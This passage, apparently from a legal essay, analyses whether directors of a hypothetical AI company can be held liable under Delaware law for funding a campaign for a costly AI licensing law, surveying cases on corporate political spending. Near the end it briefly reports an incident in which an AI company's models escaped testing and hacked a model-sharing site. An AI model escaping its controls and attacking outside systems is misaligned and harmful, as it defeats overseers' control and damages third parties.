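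The test for futility comes from the Delaware Supreme Court's *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg* (2021). Facebook had planned to change its share structure so that Mark Zuckerberg could reduce his ownership but keep voting control. Stockholders sued, and the company dropped the plan in a settlement. Facebook spent $21.8 million on its defense and paid another $68.7 million in the settlement, according to Goodwin's *United Food's “New” Delaware Demand Futility Test* (2021). A pension fund then sued current and former directors to recover the company's costs (Savitt, McLeod and Reddy, *Delaware Supreme Court Announces New Demand Futility Test*, 2021). The fund lost because it had not first demanded that the board sue and could not show that at least half the board was unable to consider such a demand fairly.

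Judges now assess each director separately. A director fails the test if she gained a material personal benefit from the alleged misconduct, faces a substantial likelihood of liability, or lacks independence from someone who did gain or does face liability. If at least half the directors fail, the stockholder can sue without first demanding that the board do so. According to *Delaware Supreme Court Adopts Refined Test for Analyzing Demand Futility* in Business Law Today, the test is mainly about whether directors can be impartial about the lawsuit, and much less about the decision that led to it.

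The case against the hurried board would probably fail because of an exculpation clause, a charter provision that frees directors from paying damages for careless decisions. Delaware's legislature permitted these clauses by adding section 102(b)(7) to the corporation statute after *Van Gorkom*, amid fears that companies could not insure their directors. Large companies commonly have such a clause, and Northlake can be assumed to have one. The clause cannot excuse disloyalty or bad faith.

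Directors with this protection do not face a substantial likelihood of liability for breaching the duty of care, as Holland & Knight (2021) emphasized in its account of the Zuckerberg decision. The hedge fund would therefore have to make a demand on the directors who approved the $20 million in five minutes. Those directors would control any claim against themselves, even though they may have breached their duty of care. They could also meet again, read the estimate properly and approve the remaining spending if they still liked the campaign, this time with much better legal protection.

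A 2022 amendment lets charters shield certain senior officers from some damages claims, but not from derivative claims, which are brought on the company's behalf. Northlake's chief executive could therefore still owe damages for gross negligence as an officer. The board would ordinarily decide whether to pursue that claim.

The candid board is in a worse position because exculpation does not cover bad faith. If all nine directors approved the minutes, the hedge fund could plausibly argue that each faces a substantial likelihood of liability, and a judge would probably let the suit proceed without the fund first demanding that the board bring it. The result could change if most of those directors left before the fund sued, because the test applies to the board in office when the suit begins.

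### What a court could order

The hedge fund could easily prove part of the loss, the $20 million that Northlake spent. If the directors spent it in bad faith, a court could order them to repay the company, which would be about $2.2 million each if they shared it equally. That would still be a small recovery for Northlake. Facebook spent more than $20 million just to defend the lawsuit over its share plan.

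The licensing law's cost is about $12.3 billion in today's money, but legislators would have imposed it. The fund would have to prove that they would not have passed the law without Northlake's campaign. Suppose the bill had a 40 percent chance of passing without the campaign and 45 percent with it. If the bill passes, and the campaign could only have helped it, the probability that the campaign made the difference is 5/45, or about 11 percent. Civil courts normally require proof that something is more likely than not. By the same calculation, the fund could meet that standard only if the campaign more than doubled the bill's chance of passing.

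The fund could not avoid the problem by asking for the $635 million expected cost instead. That figure is an average over futures in which the law does and does not pass, which is useful to a board deciding in advance, but a court awards damages for what happened. Delaware judges tend to resolve doubts about the size of a loss against a disloyal director, but the stockholder must first connect the loss to the disloyalty. Shlensky had a similar difficulty in 1968 because he had not adequately alleged that night games would earn the Cubs more than they cost.

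The fund could instead seek an injunction, a court order to stop the spending. The exculpation clause does not rule this out, because an injunction does not require the directors to pay anything. The fund would still have to satisfy the demand rule and show that it would probably win at trial, that waiting would cause irreparable harm, and that this harm outweighed the harm of stopping the campaign.

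The $20 million is not irreparable harm if the directors can repay it. The fund has a better argument about the loss the law itself would cause, because damages may not be able to repair a loss that is nearly impossible to prove afterward. But the fund would have to persuade a judge that the campaign was likely to cause that loss, which again requires predicting what a legislature would do.

Delay would also be a problem. Wright awarded Moran his records nearly eight months after Moran formally demanded them, even though the company did not defend the case. A bill could pass or fail in much less time. A fund that already had the candid board's minutes might move faster, but an injunction would restrain only Northlake. Legislators could still pass the bill without Northlake's help.

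### Where the legal limit lies

The prepared board is safe, and the hurried board is probably safe from damages, but the candid board has a real legal problem. Although all three spend the same money on the same bill, the candid directors acted for a purpose they themselves described as separate from the company's interests. That undermines the presumption in their favor and means the exculpation clause doesn't protect them.

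It also makes it harder for Northlake to pay the directors' legal bills. Under the Delaware Code, a company may reimburse a director's expenses in a derivative suit if she acted in good faith and reasonably believed she was acting in, or not against, the company's best interests. The candid board's minutes would weaken the directors' case on both points. A director held liable would also need the court's permission to recover her expenses. The company may buy insurance against liabilities it cannot reimburse, so the directors would not necessarily pay everything themselves.

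The directors would have a defense. Delaware's statute lets companies donate "for the public welfare", and $20 million is trivial for a company worth $500 billion. If Northlake gave that much to a hospital, a court would very likely assume that the gift brought some goodwill. But here the directors expected a loss more than thirty times the size of the payment and disclaimed any return to stockholders. Delaware judges do not appear to have ruled on a case in which a board put similar statements in writing.

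A prudent board would therefore treat the candid board's position as the legal limit, which is much narrower than a ban on supporting costly regulation. Directors who invent a business case for the minutes to get around that limit would also be acting in bad faith, although a stockholder would have trouble exposing this without their private messages. The threat of liability probably deters boards more from announcing indifference to stockholders than from backing a bill.

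### A director with a private interest

The analysis changes if a director stands to gain personally. Suppose a Northlake director owns a fifth of a firm that tests AI models, and the licensing law would raise the firm's profits by $50 million a year. Her share of $10 million a year could easily affect her vote. If she tells the board about the stake and leaves the decision to the other eight directors, the business judgment rule should still protect them, because judges mainly care whether a majority has a conflict. If she hides the stake and campaigns for the spending, she has probably breached her duty of loyalty, and the exculpation clause will not protect her.

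Delaware courts can make a disloyal director give up her profit even if the company has lost nothing. In *Guth v. Loft* (1939), the Delaware Supreme Court made Charles Guth, the president of the candy company Loft, hand over his stock in Pepsi-Cola, a business he had built up with Loft's money and staff. Northlake's director would be harder to pursue, because her profit, like Northlake's loss, depends on what the legislature does. If her firm received part of the $20 million, for instance to write a report for the campaign, a court could trace that gain much more easily.

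A stake in a rival could bias a director in either direction. She might favor the law if the rival could comply more cheaply than Northlake, or oppose it if it would hurt the rival more. The Delaware Code now defines a director's material interest as a benefit that stockholders generally do not share and that would reasonably be expected to impair her objectivity. A few rival shares held through an index fund are very unlikely to qualify.

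SB 21 also makes a conflict harder to prove at a listed company. If the board finds that a director is independent under stock exchange rules, judges must presume that she is disinterested in any transaction to which she is not a party. A stockholder can rebut this only with "substantial and particularized facts". The presumption could help the director who owns a fifth of the testing firm, because a person can be independent of Northlake and still profit from the bill. But that stake would probably overcome the presumption, because the firm's business depends on the bill.

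The larger change concerns transactions with insiders. As Rohrbacher, Zeberkiewicz and Uebler (2020) argued in *Finding Safe Harbor*, section 144 of the statute originally only stopped such transactions from being automatically voidable. The amended section bars damages and injunctions over a director's conflict if disinterested directors approve the deal in good faith, knowing the facts and without gross negligence. It also bars them if disinterested stockholders approve the deal in an informed vote, or if the deal is proven fair.

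These provisions clearly cover a contract under which Northlake buys testing from its director's firm. They fit the lobbying campaign less well because that spending is not a transaction with the firm, so a judge might apply the older law of loyalty instead. The wording for controlling stockholders is broader, covering any act that gives the controller a benefit not shared with other stockholders. If Northlake's controlling founder owned the testing firm, the campaign might be covered too. The founder could then escape liability by having a properly informed committee of disinterested directors approve it.

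Under the Delaware Supreme Court's 2024 *Match* decision, a controller like the founder needed approval from both an independent committee and the other stockholders to get the business judgment rule's protection. SB 21 now makes either approval sufficient, except when the controller is taking the company private.

Six weeks after the governor signed the bill, Thomas Rutledge, a stockholder of Clearway Energy, challenged it. He claimed that Clearway had overpaid its majority stockholder for an asset connected to an Idaho wind project, at a price that rose from $107 million to $117 million. He argued that the legislature could not take away the Court of Chancery's power to grant a remedy, or apply the new rules to earlier transactions. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected both arguments in February 2026, reasoning that Chancery could still hear fiduciary claims and that the legislature could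 change the substantive law governing them. Stockholders can still sue, but the standards and remedies have changed, as WilmerHale noted in *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026). The court did not consider the new limits on inspecting records, because Rutledge had not challenged them.

In *Who Will Control AI?*, Natalia Renta (2025) of the advocacy group Americans for Financial Reform sees SB 21 as part of a race to the bottom among states. Renta criticizes Delaware for changing its law after Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg threatened to reincorporate their companies elsewhere, and says insiders can now escape scrutiny for self-dealing more easily. That criticism is strongest when a founder does business with the company he or she controls. The business judgment rule already protected a Northlake board with no private stake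 in the licensing bill, so the new limits on inspecting its emails matter more to it than the changes to section 144.

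## Court cases on corporate political activity

Stockholders have been suing over their companies' politics for more than fifty years. Judges have mostly treated political activity like any other business decision, so directors usually win. This counts against premise 3, that directors breach their duty if they have the company support a costly safety law. But in the leading cases the companies were opposing a law, or supporting one they expected to profit from, so a court would have to extend those cases to cover a board that backs a law contrary to its company's financial interests.

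### Disney and the Florida schools bill

In February 2022 the Florida House of Representatives passed House Bill 1557, which barred certain lessons about sexual orientation and gender identity through third grade and restricted them for older pupils. The Walt Disney Company, one of Florida's largest employers, had given money to the bill's sponsors and took no public position on the bill. On March 7 its chief executive, Robert Chapek, told employees in a memo not to mistake the company's silence for a lack of support for gay and transgender people. Actors, writers and animators called the memo weak, and some employees demanded that Disney oppose the bill.

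The Florida Senate passed the bill the next day, and Disney's directors questioned Chapek and the head of corporate affairs at a special meeting on "Political Engagement and Communications". On March 9 Chapek told the annual stockholder meeting that Disney had opposed the bill from the start but had thought it could achieve more behind the scenes. He said the company would now join a petition against similar laws. Governor Ron DeSantis signed the bill on March 28, and Disney announced that it wanted the legislature to repeal the law or the courts to strike it down.

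Florida politicians then targeted Disney's special tax district. Since 1967 Disney had largely governed the 25,000 acres around Walt Disney World through the district, which could levy taxes and write building codes much as a county does. In April 2022 the legislature voted to dissolve it from June 2023, and DeSantis said he would make Disney responsible for more than $1 billion of the district's debts. The legislature later abandoned the dissolution, but in February 2023 the state took control of the district's governing board. Between March 1 and November 9, 2022, Disney's shares fell about 40 percent, from $145.70 to $86.75.

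Kenneth Simeone, a Disney stockholder, demanded company records in July 2022. He suspected that the directors had put their own politics ahead of stockholders' interests or ignored the risk to the company. Disney gave him 73 pages, including the relevant board minutes and its policies on political giving, but refused to hand over emails or the questionnaires in which directors disclose their outside ties. Simeone sued for the rest. Vice Chancellor Lori Will of the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled against him in *Simeone v. Walt Disney Company* (2023) on three independent grounds.

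The judge first found that the purposes stated in the demand were those of Simeone's lawyers. A lawyer in his family had suggested the demand, and the Thomas More Society, a public-interest law firm that champions "Life, Family, and Freedom", was advancing the costs. Simeone had first worried that his property taxes would go up. He testified that he only wanted to find out from the lawsuit who at Disney had made the decision.

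She also found that he already had every record he needed. The minutes covered the board's discussions, and Disney confirmed that it had no other board-level documents on the subject.

Her other ground, which matters most for AI companies, was that Simeone had not met even the low standard for investigating wrongdoing, because he had shown only that he disagreed with a business decision. Will reasoned that directors may decide whether the company should speak on a public issue, and may consider employees' views because the workforce drives the company's profits. It was the board's job to weigh the political risk of opposing the bill against the damage that silence might do to morale. Simeone pointed out that several directors were involved with groups that opposed the bill, such as the Human Rights Campaign. Will did not think this gave them a conflict of interest, and noted that the company's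 initial silence did not suggest that the directors were activists.

The fall in Disney's share price did not help Simeone either. The only analyst's report he cited attributed it to other causes, including losses at Disney's streaming service and a general decline in media stocks. He also could not show that anyone had threatened the tax district before Disney spoke out. A Florida legislator first raised the idea publicly on March 30, two days after Disney's second statement, and DeSantis's earlier warnings had been vague. Will therefore did not have to decide whether defying a specific threat could be grounds for suspicion. That question could matter to an AI company whose government dislikes its views on safety.

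In *Disney*, a commentary for the law firm Cooley, Cydney Posner expected the ruling to give some comfort to boards caught in the culture wars. It could give Northlake's board some comfort too, but it is a trial court's decision about access to records, and Will was not asked to decide whether directors owed damages. Still, a stockholder who cannot meet the low standard for seeing records is unlikely to meet the much higher one for damages.

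A more serious limit of the Disney case is that House Bill 1557 regulated schools and would have cost Disney little or nothing directly. Disney's directors weighed a vague risk of political trouble against staff discontent. Northlake's directors have their own finance staff's estimate that the licensing law would cost $2 billion a year. They could use Disney's reasoning if, for example, the company's researchers were threatening to leave over safety, but they would need to believe that keeping those researchers was worth a great deal.

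In another respect Northlake is in a better position than Disney, because an AI licensing law is far more relevant to its business than school lessons were to Disney's. Will cited a 2023 article in which Leo Strine urged boards to take policy positions only after deliberating, and based on how directly the issue affects the company. She relied heavily on the evidence that Disney's board had deliberated. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell argued that board deliberation should not become a requirement, since directors can set a general policy and leave particular statements to management. That seems right for a chief executive's speech, but Northlake's directors should still meet to discuss a $20 million campaign.

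### Starbucks and the stockholder with 56 shares

The National Center for Public Policy Research, a conservative advocacy group, owned 56 of Starbucks' roughly 1.15 billion shares, a stake worth about $6,000. In March 2022 it demanded that the company retract its diversity programs. The board refused after consulting outside lawyers and other specialists, and the group sued the directors.

Stanley Bastian, chief judge of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Washington, dismissed the suit in *National Center for Public Policy Research v. Schultz* (2023). A stockholder who brings a derivative suit must represent the other stockholders fairly, and Bastian found that the National Center was pursuing its own political campaign at their expense. It had urged people to vote against every Starbucks director, and its own proposals at the company had won 1 percent and 3 percent of the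 possible votes. He also held that it had not shown anything wrong with the way the board considered its demand, so the business judgment rule protected the board's refusal. He wrote that the group was free to invest elsewhere if it remained unhappy.

The group's Stefan Padfield objected in *How Starbucks Avoided Accountability for Racial Discrimination* (2023) that the ruling leaves stockholders who disapprove of illegal discrimination with no recourse except to sell their shares. That somewhat overstates the ruling's effect, because half of the decision was about this particular plaintiff. A pension fund with a billion dollars invested in Northlake and no political program would be much harder to dismiss as unrepresentative, though it would still have to overcome the board's business judgment.

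Starbucks' diversity programs were company policy and the suit did not concern legislation, so the case only loosely resembles Northlake's. It is more relevant to Microsoft, because Bastian applied the law of Washington State, where Microsoft is also incorporated, and found it about as deferential as Delaware's.

### Money spent on a ballot measure

In 1971 San Francisco voted on Proposition T, which would have banned new buildings taller than 72 feet unless voters approved them in advance. The utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) gave $10,000 to the campaign against the measure. Three stockholders sued to make the directors repay the money. They accepted that the directors had been honest, but argued that the company had no legal power to make political contributions and that directors may not give away stockholders' money without their consent.

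Kane, writing for a California appeals court, rejected both arguments in *Marsili v. Pacific Gas & Elec. Co.* in 1975. He reasoned that state law let a company do anything incidental to its business, and that neither PG&E's charter nor California's statutes prohibited political spending. The executive committee had investigated the measure and concluded that it would raise the company's taxes and interfere with its building plans, including a substation it was about to construct. The city controller estimated that the measure would raise PG&E's property tax by about $380,000 in the first year and by $1,135,000 a year within a decade. PG&E had also checked that the campaign was competently organized before paying. Kane concluded that the $10,000 was not a gift, and told the stockholders to take their wider complaints about corporate money in politics to the legislature.

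Opponents of Northlake's campaign would probably cite this case. PG&E's directors spent $10,000 to avoid a cost 38 times as large in a single year. On the finance staff's figures, Northlake's directors would spend $20 million to make a large cost more likely. Kane's reasoning would protect them only if they were seeking some other benefit to the company.

*Marsili* does not support the stronger claim, that directors must oppose costly regulation, either. Kane held that PG&E's directors were allowed to fight Proposition T. He did not suggest that staying out of it would have breached their duty, and he deferred to them so readily that he would probably have deferred to that decision too.

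### U.S. Steel and the tax it kept paying

The closest of the older cases is *Kelly v. Bell*, in which a company agreed to bear a cost the law no longer imposed. In the 1950s Pennsylvania stopped taxing factory machinery as real estate, except in Allegheny County, around Pittsburgh, where many towns depended on the revenue. In the steel town of Clairton, U.S. Steel's machinery made up 54 percent of the property-tax base. By 1957 the county's economy was in poor shape, and many people blamed the tax for keeping new industry away. U.S. Steel, which owned about 42 percent of the taxed machinery in the county, badly wanted the legislature to repeal the tax, but the towns resisted.

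U.S. Steel and five other large manufacturers broke the deadlock by offering to voluntarily keep paying tax on their existing machinery if the bill passed, so that only new machinery would be exempt. The legislature passed the bill, and U.S. Steel kept its promise. By the late 1960s it was paying roughly $5 million a year that it did not legally owe. Two stockholders sued the directors to recover the payments, which they put at more than $29 million in total and called a waste of corporate assets.

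Duffy (1969), in *Kelly v. Bell*, agreed with the stockholders on several points. As chancellor of the Delaware Court of Chancery, he found that the county had no power to collect the tax and that U.S. Steel had no binding contract to pay it, so the payments were legally donations. But Delaware law allows donations for the public welfare, and U.S. Steel had good reasons for making them because it wanted the new law to remain in force and had to maintain a working relationship with the towns.

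Duffy called $5 million a year "an enormous sum by almost any test", but weighed it against what U.S. Steel had paid in local taxes before, what the company could expect to save on old and new machinery, and how much the towns relied on it. The company estimated it saved $72 million from 1958 through 1968, after subtracting the payments. Most of the directors had not known about the promise until the lawsuit. Duffy accepted this because a company of that size has to delegate a good deal, including many of its tax affairs.

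The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the decision the next year. Carey (1970), in *Kelly v. Bell*, doubted that the payments were really gifts, since the officers had good reason to expect a substantial financial benefit. He saw no need to decide whether they were, because the officers had used honest business judgment and had no personal stake. Carey added that even if the promise had violated Pennsylvania's public policy, the directors would not necessarily have been liable for keeping it.

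In *Kelly*, two Delaware courts approved U.S. Steel's decision to take on a burden to help pass a law. The company acted partly from what Duffy described as a recognition of its responsibility to the communities around its plants, but it wanted the law because it would save money. *Kelly* would fit Northlake well if the board accepted licensing as part of a legislative bargain worth more to the company than the $12.3 billion cost, but it does not cover a board that expects the company to lose money on the bargain as a whole.

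Duffy also emphasized that U.S. Steel had made its offer openly, in public meetings and in letters to legislators. He contrasted this with a New Jersey case in which a land developer privately promised to pay off a town's school bonds if residents dropped their protests against a bill. The court refused to enforce the promise because the developer was buying off opposition to legislation. Northlake can offer to pay for public testing laboratories if the licensing bill passes, but it should be wary of privately paying the bill's critics to drop their opposition.

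### When the political spending is illegal

Directors can lose the courts' deference if the company's political spending breaks the law. AT&T provided about $1.5 million of communications services for the 1968 Democratic convention and had not collected the money nearly four years later. Two stockholders sued the directors, claiming that the uncollected debt was in effect an illegal campaign contribution.

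The trial judge dismissed the case because deciding whether to pursue a debt is normally a matter for the board. A federal appeals court reversed the dismissal. In *Miller v. American Telephone & Telegraph Company*, Seitz (1974) agreed that the business judgment rule would have protected an ordinary failure to collect, but held that it could not protect a breach of the federal ban on corporate campaign contributions. Congress had passed the ban partly to stop companies from using stockholders' money for politics without their consent, so he thought it especially appropriate to let stockholders enforce it through the directors' fiduciary duty.

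Seitz applied the law of New York, where AT&T was incorporated. One of his precedents was a 1909 case in which an amusement park manager used company money to silence people threatening to report the park for opening illegally on Sundays. The manager had to repay the money even though he had spent it for the company's benefit.

The AT&T stockholders still had to prove that the company had made a gift to the Democrats, that the gift was connected with a federal election, and that its purpose was to influence the result. At a minimum, they had to rule out legitimate business reasons for not collecting the debt. In *Miller v. American Telephone & Telegraph Company* (1975), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania dismissed the renewed case against the directors because it had no jurisdiction over them. None of them lived in Pennsylvania, and the board had met there only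 three times in about 300 meetings since 1952. An appeals court affirmed the dismissal in 1976, so no court ever found that the directors had done anything wrong.

*Miller* does not threaten Northlake's campaign as planned, because lobbying for a licensing law and buying advertisements for it are both legal. But federal law bars corporations from contributing directly to candidates for Congress. If the board diverted $1 million of the budget to the reelection campaign of the bill's sponsor in Congress, a stockholder could argue that the business judgment rule did not apply to that $1 million. The sponsor's support for regulation would not make the contribution legal.

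### Whether stockholders consented

The best-known decisions about corporate political speech come from the U.S. Supreme Court, but they mostly concern what the government may forbid and have little about what directors owe stockholders. The exception is *Cort v. Ash* (1975), which began with advertisements that Bethlehem Steel ran during the 1972 presidential campaign. They appeared in national magazines and in newspapers in 19 towns where the company had plants. A lawyer told the Court at oral argument that a stockholder named Ash sued the company and 12 of its directors and executives a little over five weeks before the election. Ash considered the advertisements "blatantly partisan" and argued that they violated the same federal ban as in *Miller*.

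The justices held unanimously that the ban did not give stockholders a federal right to sue for damages. Investors entrust their money to directors on the understanding that state law will generally govern a company's internal affairs, so a stockholder with Ash's complaint had to seek a remedy under state law. The decision did not rule out Seitz's approach, which treated a violation of the ban as a breach of directors' duties under state law.

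In *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that barred companies from spending money on ballot measures that didn't materially affect their business. Massachusetts argued that the law protected stockholders who disagreed with the company's position. Justice Lewis Powell replied that those stockholders could vote for different directors, or bring a derivative suit if the directors spent the money for an improper purpose or to serve themselves. He added that nobody had forced them to buy the shares and that they could sell at any time. The Court gave a similar answer in *Citizens United* (2010), when it struck down the federal ban on independent election spending by corporations but left the ban on direct contributions in place.

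Under *Bellotti* and *Citizens United*, a legislature would have great difficulty banning Northlake from advertising for the licensing bill. But these cases give the directors no defense against Northlake's own stockholders. The First Amendment restricts the government, and the company's right to speak does not determine who inside the company decides what it says. In *Bellotti*, Powell cited derivative suits as one of the protections stockholders already had.

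Critics think those protections are too weak. In a 2010 *Harvard Law Review* article that Will cites, the law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Robert Jackson noted that the law treats political speech like an ordinary business decision, and objected that directors' political interests may differ from those of stockholders. They recommended extra safeguards, such as requiring independent directors to approve or oversee political speech. PG&E's stockholders had argued more bluntly that they had never agreed to finance anyone's politics. A person who buys Northlake shares to save for retirement presumably trusts the board to sell AI, but may not want to fund its views on legislation.

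The usual reply is that stockholders consent by investing. In the Disney case, Vice Chancellor Will wrote that people buy shares understanding that the board directs the company's affairs. Disney had also told stockholders, in a policy published in 2020, that it would take part in political debates. Northlake could easily publish a similar policy before spending the $20 million.

This reply is legally sound but only partly convincing. Someone who holds Northlake stock through an index fund in her workplace pension may not know it and cannot sell that stock separately. Even an investor who can sell will get a price that already reflects any damage. But the objection applies just as much to money spent against a safety law. If Northlake needs its stockholders' consent to spend $20 million supporting the licensing bill, it also needs their consent to spend $20 million fighting it. The objection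 may justify reforming corporate law, but it does not support the idea that directors must oppose regulation.

### Gifts with no direct return

Courts have also let companies, within generous limits, give money to causes that will probably never bring them a measurable return. In 1951 A.P. Smith, a New Jersey manufacturer of equipment for water and gas systems, decided to give $1,500 to Princeton University. Some stockholders questioned the gift, so the company asked a court to declare it lawful. The New Jersey Supreme Court did so in *A.P. Smith Mfg. Co. v. Barlow* (1953). In the passage that Duffy later quoted in *Kelly*, the court allowed gifts that directors reasonably believe will both help the public and advance the company's interests, including its interests as a member of the community.

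New Jersey also had numerical limits on corporate gifts. According to Casebriefs' *A. P. Smith Mfg. Co. v. Barlow*, a gift was supposed to be less than 1 percent of the company's capital and surplus, and the recipient could not own more than 10 percent of the company's stock. Delaware has no fixed percentage, and its courts ask whether a gift's size is reasonable.

The Court of Chancery applied that test in *Theodora Holding Corporation v. Henderson* in 1969. Girard Henderson had caused Alexander Dawson, Inc. to give stock worth about $528,000 to a charitable foundation he controlled, to help pay for a camp for underprivileged boys. The company had income of more than $19 million that year, according to LexPlug's *Theodora Holding Corporation v. Henderson*. The gift was therefore less than 3 percent of income, below the 5 percent that federal tax law then let companies deduct for charitable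 gifts. The court upheld the gift and treated the tax limit as a helpful guide to what was reasonable.

In *Kahn v. Sullivan* (1991), stockholders challenged Occidental Petroleum's agreement to spend roughly $85 million on a Los Angeles museum that would carry the name of its chairman, Armand Hammer, and display his art collection. The parties settled on terms that let the museum go ahead. The trial judge approved the settlement with obvious reluctance, and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed. The courts decided whether the stockholders were getting a reasonable deal for claims that would have been hard to win. There was no trial on whether the gift was proper, so the case does not prove that directors can give away almost anything, although people sometimes cite it for that.

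The $20 million would pass any plausible test of size for a company as large as Northlake. The tax guide would be less helpful if Northlake were losing money, as some AI companies are, because the guide is a percentage of taxable income and Northlake would have none. A judge would probably look at the company's assets or market value instead.

It is harder to say whether a judge would count the cost of the licensing law as part of the gift. Nearly all of the campaign's $635 million expected cost comes from the higher chance that the law will pass. Northlake would not be giving that money to anybody, so a judge might well leave it out. The gift cases offer no guidance on this, because A.P. Smith's donation to Princeton carried no risk of a later cost like the $2 billion a year that Northlake would face under the law.

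Besides limiting the size of a gift, the *A.P. Smith* test requires directors to believe that the gift will help the company as well as the public, even if only through goodwill. Judges very rarely ask for proof, but a board cannot easily claim to meet this requirement if it has recorded its belief that the gift will only hurt stockholders.

### Has any court held directors liable for supporting regulation?

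None of the courts in these cases held directors liable for lawfully supporting regulation. This section covers selected prominent cases and is not based on a systematic search of every state's reported decisions, so a contrary ruling may exist. Many stockholder suits also settle before a judge rules on the directors' conduct.

The lack of such a ruling is encouraging for Northlake's board, but it is limited evidence because courts have had few opportunities to decide what happens when a board supports a costly law and admits that it has no business reason. Companies seldom campaign for laws that they expect to lose money on, and those that support costly rules can usually give a business reason.

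## When a costly safety law can serve stockholders

Premise 2, that binding safety regulation harms stockholders' interests, can be false even for an expensive law. Northlake's finance staff estimated what the licensing law would cost, but the board also needs to know how the company would benefit. If the law makes a ruinous accident less likely, stockholders could gain from it despite its cost of $2 billion a year.

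### How much risk the law would have to remove

At a 10 percent discount rate, the law costs Northlake about $12.3 billion in today's money. Suppose its only benefit is to reduce the chance that an AI disaster wipes out the company. Each percentage point of risk removed is worth 1 percent of Northlake's $500 billion value, or $5 billion, so the law pays for itself if it cuts the risk by about 2.5 points, say from 6 percent to 3.5 percent. If the disaster would only halve Northlake's value, the law would have to cut the risk by about 5 points.

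But the board is voting on a campaign, which may only make the law more likely to pass. If the campaign raises the chance of passage by five percentage points, it adds 5 percent of the law's cost to Northlake's expected costs and 5 percent of the law's benefit to its expected benefits. Both are scaled down by the same proportion, while the $20 million is certain.

| Cut in the risk of losing the whole company | Net value of the law if it passes | Expected net value of the campaign |
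| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 point | –$7.3 billion | –$385 million |
| 2.5 points | +$0.2 billion | –$10 million |
| 3 points | +$2.7 billion | +$115 million |
| 5 points | +$12.7 billion | +$615 million |

With a cut of 2.5 points, the law is worth slightly more than it costs, but the campaign loses money because it spends $20 million for an expected gain of $10 million. The campaign pays for itself only if the law is worth at least $400 million more than it costs, which raises the required cut from 2.46 points to 2.54. Even if the campaign added one point to the chance of passage, a cut of 2.86 points would be enough. The board should therefore worry much more about whether the law works than about how much influence the campaign has. The $635 million loss that the candid board accepted comes from the same calculation with the benefit set to zero.

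Nobody can measure the risk of a disaster to the nearest half point. Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). A director who shares that view might consider a 2.5-point reduction a modest expectation for a serious licensing law. If a director puts Northlake's risk of ruin at only 1 percent, no law could reduce it by 2.5 points, and the director would need some other benefit to justify the spending.

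The calculation also leaves out most of what the public would gain. Stockholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, so a disaster that does $5 trillion of damage costs them the same $500 billion as one that only bankrupts Northlake. A law can therefore fail this test even when its benefits to society far exceed its costs.

### The business reasons for backing a law

A law can bind Northlake's rivals, which voluntary testing cannot do. Anthropic (2025) gave this reason for endorsing SB 53, a California AI safety bill, on September 8, 2025. It argued that competition could otherwise push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programs, and that the bill would create a "level playing field". Suppose that careless rivals cost Northlake $2.5 billion a year in profit and that licensing would end their advantage. The recovered profit would be worth about $15.4 billion today,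 more than the law costs. But if a foreign developer can sell to the same customers without a license, Northlake pays for the tests and still loses the business. Northlake also gains nothing in this way if it does little testing now, because its rivals then have no advantage to remove.

Rivals can also hurt Northlake by causing an accident. If a competitor's model disabled a power grid, frightened customers might abandon AI products in general, and Northlake has no way to test a competitor's models itself. Preventing such accidents is probably the best source for the 2.5 points. The required tests would have to catch dangerous models and cover the developers most likely to release them. The accident would also have to hurt Northlake rather than send it customers looking for a safer supplier. A careful board would not count any risk that Northlake could remove more cheaply by improving its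 own tests.

OpenAI opposed California's SB 53 before it passed. In August 2026, after an accident in which its models escaped from testing and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, the company asked the state to strengthen the law, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026).

A company may also accept one law to avoid a worse one. Suppose that without the licensing law, Northlake faces a 40 percent chance of a harsher law costing $5 billion a year. The expected cost is $2 billion a year, the same as the cost of licensing, so licensing breaks even if it removes the threat. If it only halves the chance of the harsher law, Northlake recovers only half the cost of licensing. The plan can also backfire, because once a licensing agency exists, legislators can easily use it to impose stricter rules.

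Conflicting state laws create a similar incentive. In March 2025 OpenAI asked for federal protection from them, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Asks White House to Shield AI From State Rules* (2025). By July 2026 its policy chief, Chris Lehane, was praising laws in California, New York and Illinois as steps toward a common national standard, an approach he calls "reverse federalism" (*The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, 2026). But Gizmodo, citing Politico's reporting, described it as an effort to make the patchwork of state rules as favorable as possible.

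The Great American AI Act, a federal bill released in June 2026, proposed a more direct trade. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required audits of the leading developers twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A company that backs a federal law to escape fifty state laws needs the final text to override them, or it may have to obey both the federal law and the state laws.

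Lower liability would clearly be a reason for Northlake to support licensing if the law capped damages for licensed models. Without a cap, it is a weaker reason, because American courts generally treat compliance with a safety rule as evidence of care but not as a complete defense, while a violation can be strong evidence of negligence. Licensing would also produce test records that an injured person's lawyers could demand. A license might still help Northlake buy insurance against ordinary accidents, but it would help less with catastrophes. Nolan reported that Anthropic has warned investors that the entire insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover one.

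Northlake might also win customers and keep staff by supporting the bill. These benefits do not depend on how likely the bill is to pass, because they come from the company's stand. If the campaign persuaded forty researchers to stay, and replacing each would cost $1 million, Northlake would save $40 million, twice what it spent, even if the bill failed. But that would not make up for a large expected loss from the law itself, and many customers may care more about price and speed. If the law passes, Northlake's license will no longer distinguish it, because every rival will have one too.

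### What the companies have supported

SB 53 is a poor test of premise 2 because it costs the companies little. It makes large developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic said that it and many other leading developers already followed such practices, and welcomed the exemption for smaller companies. Amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Winshell reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025) that industry lobbying had weakened the bill. Trade groups including Chamber of Progress lobbied against it anyway, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic endorses California’s AI safety bill, SB 53*.

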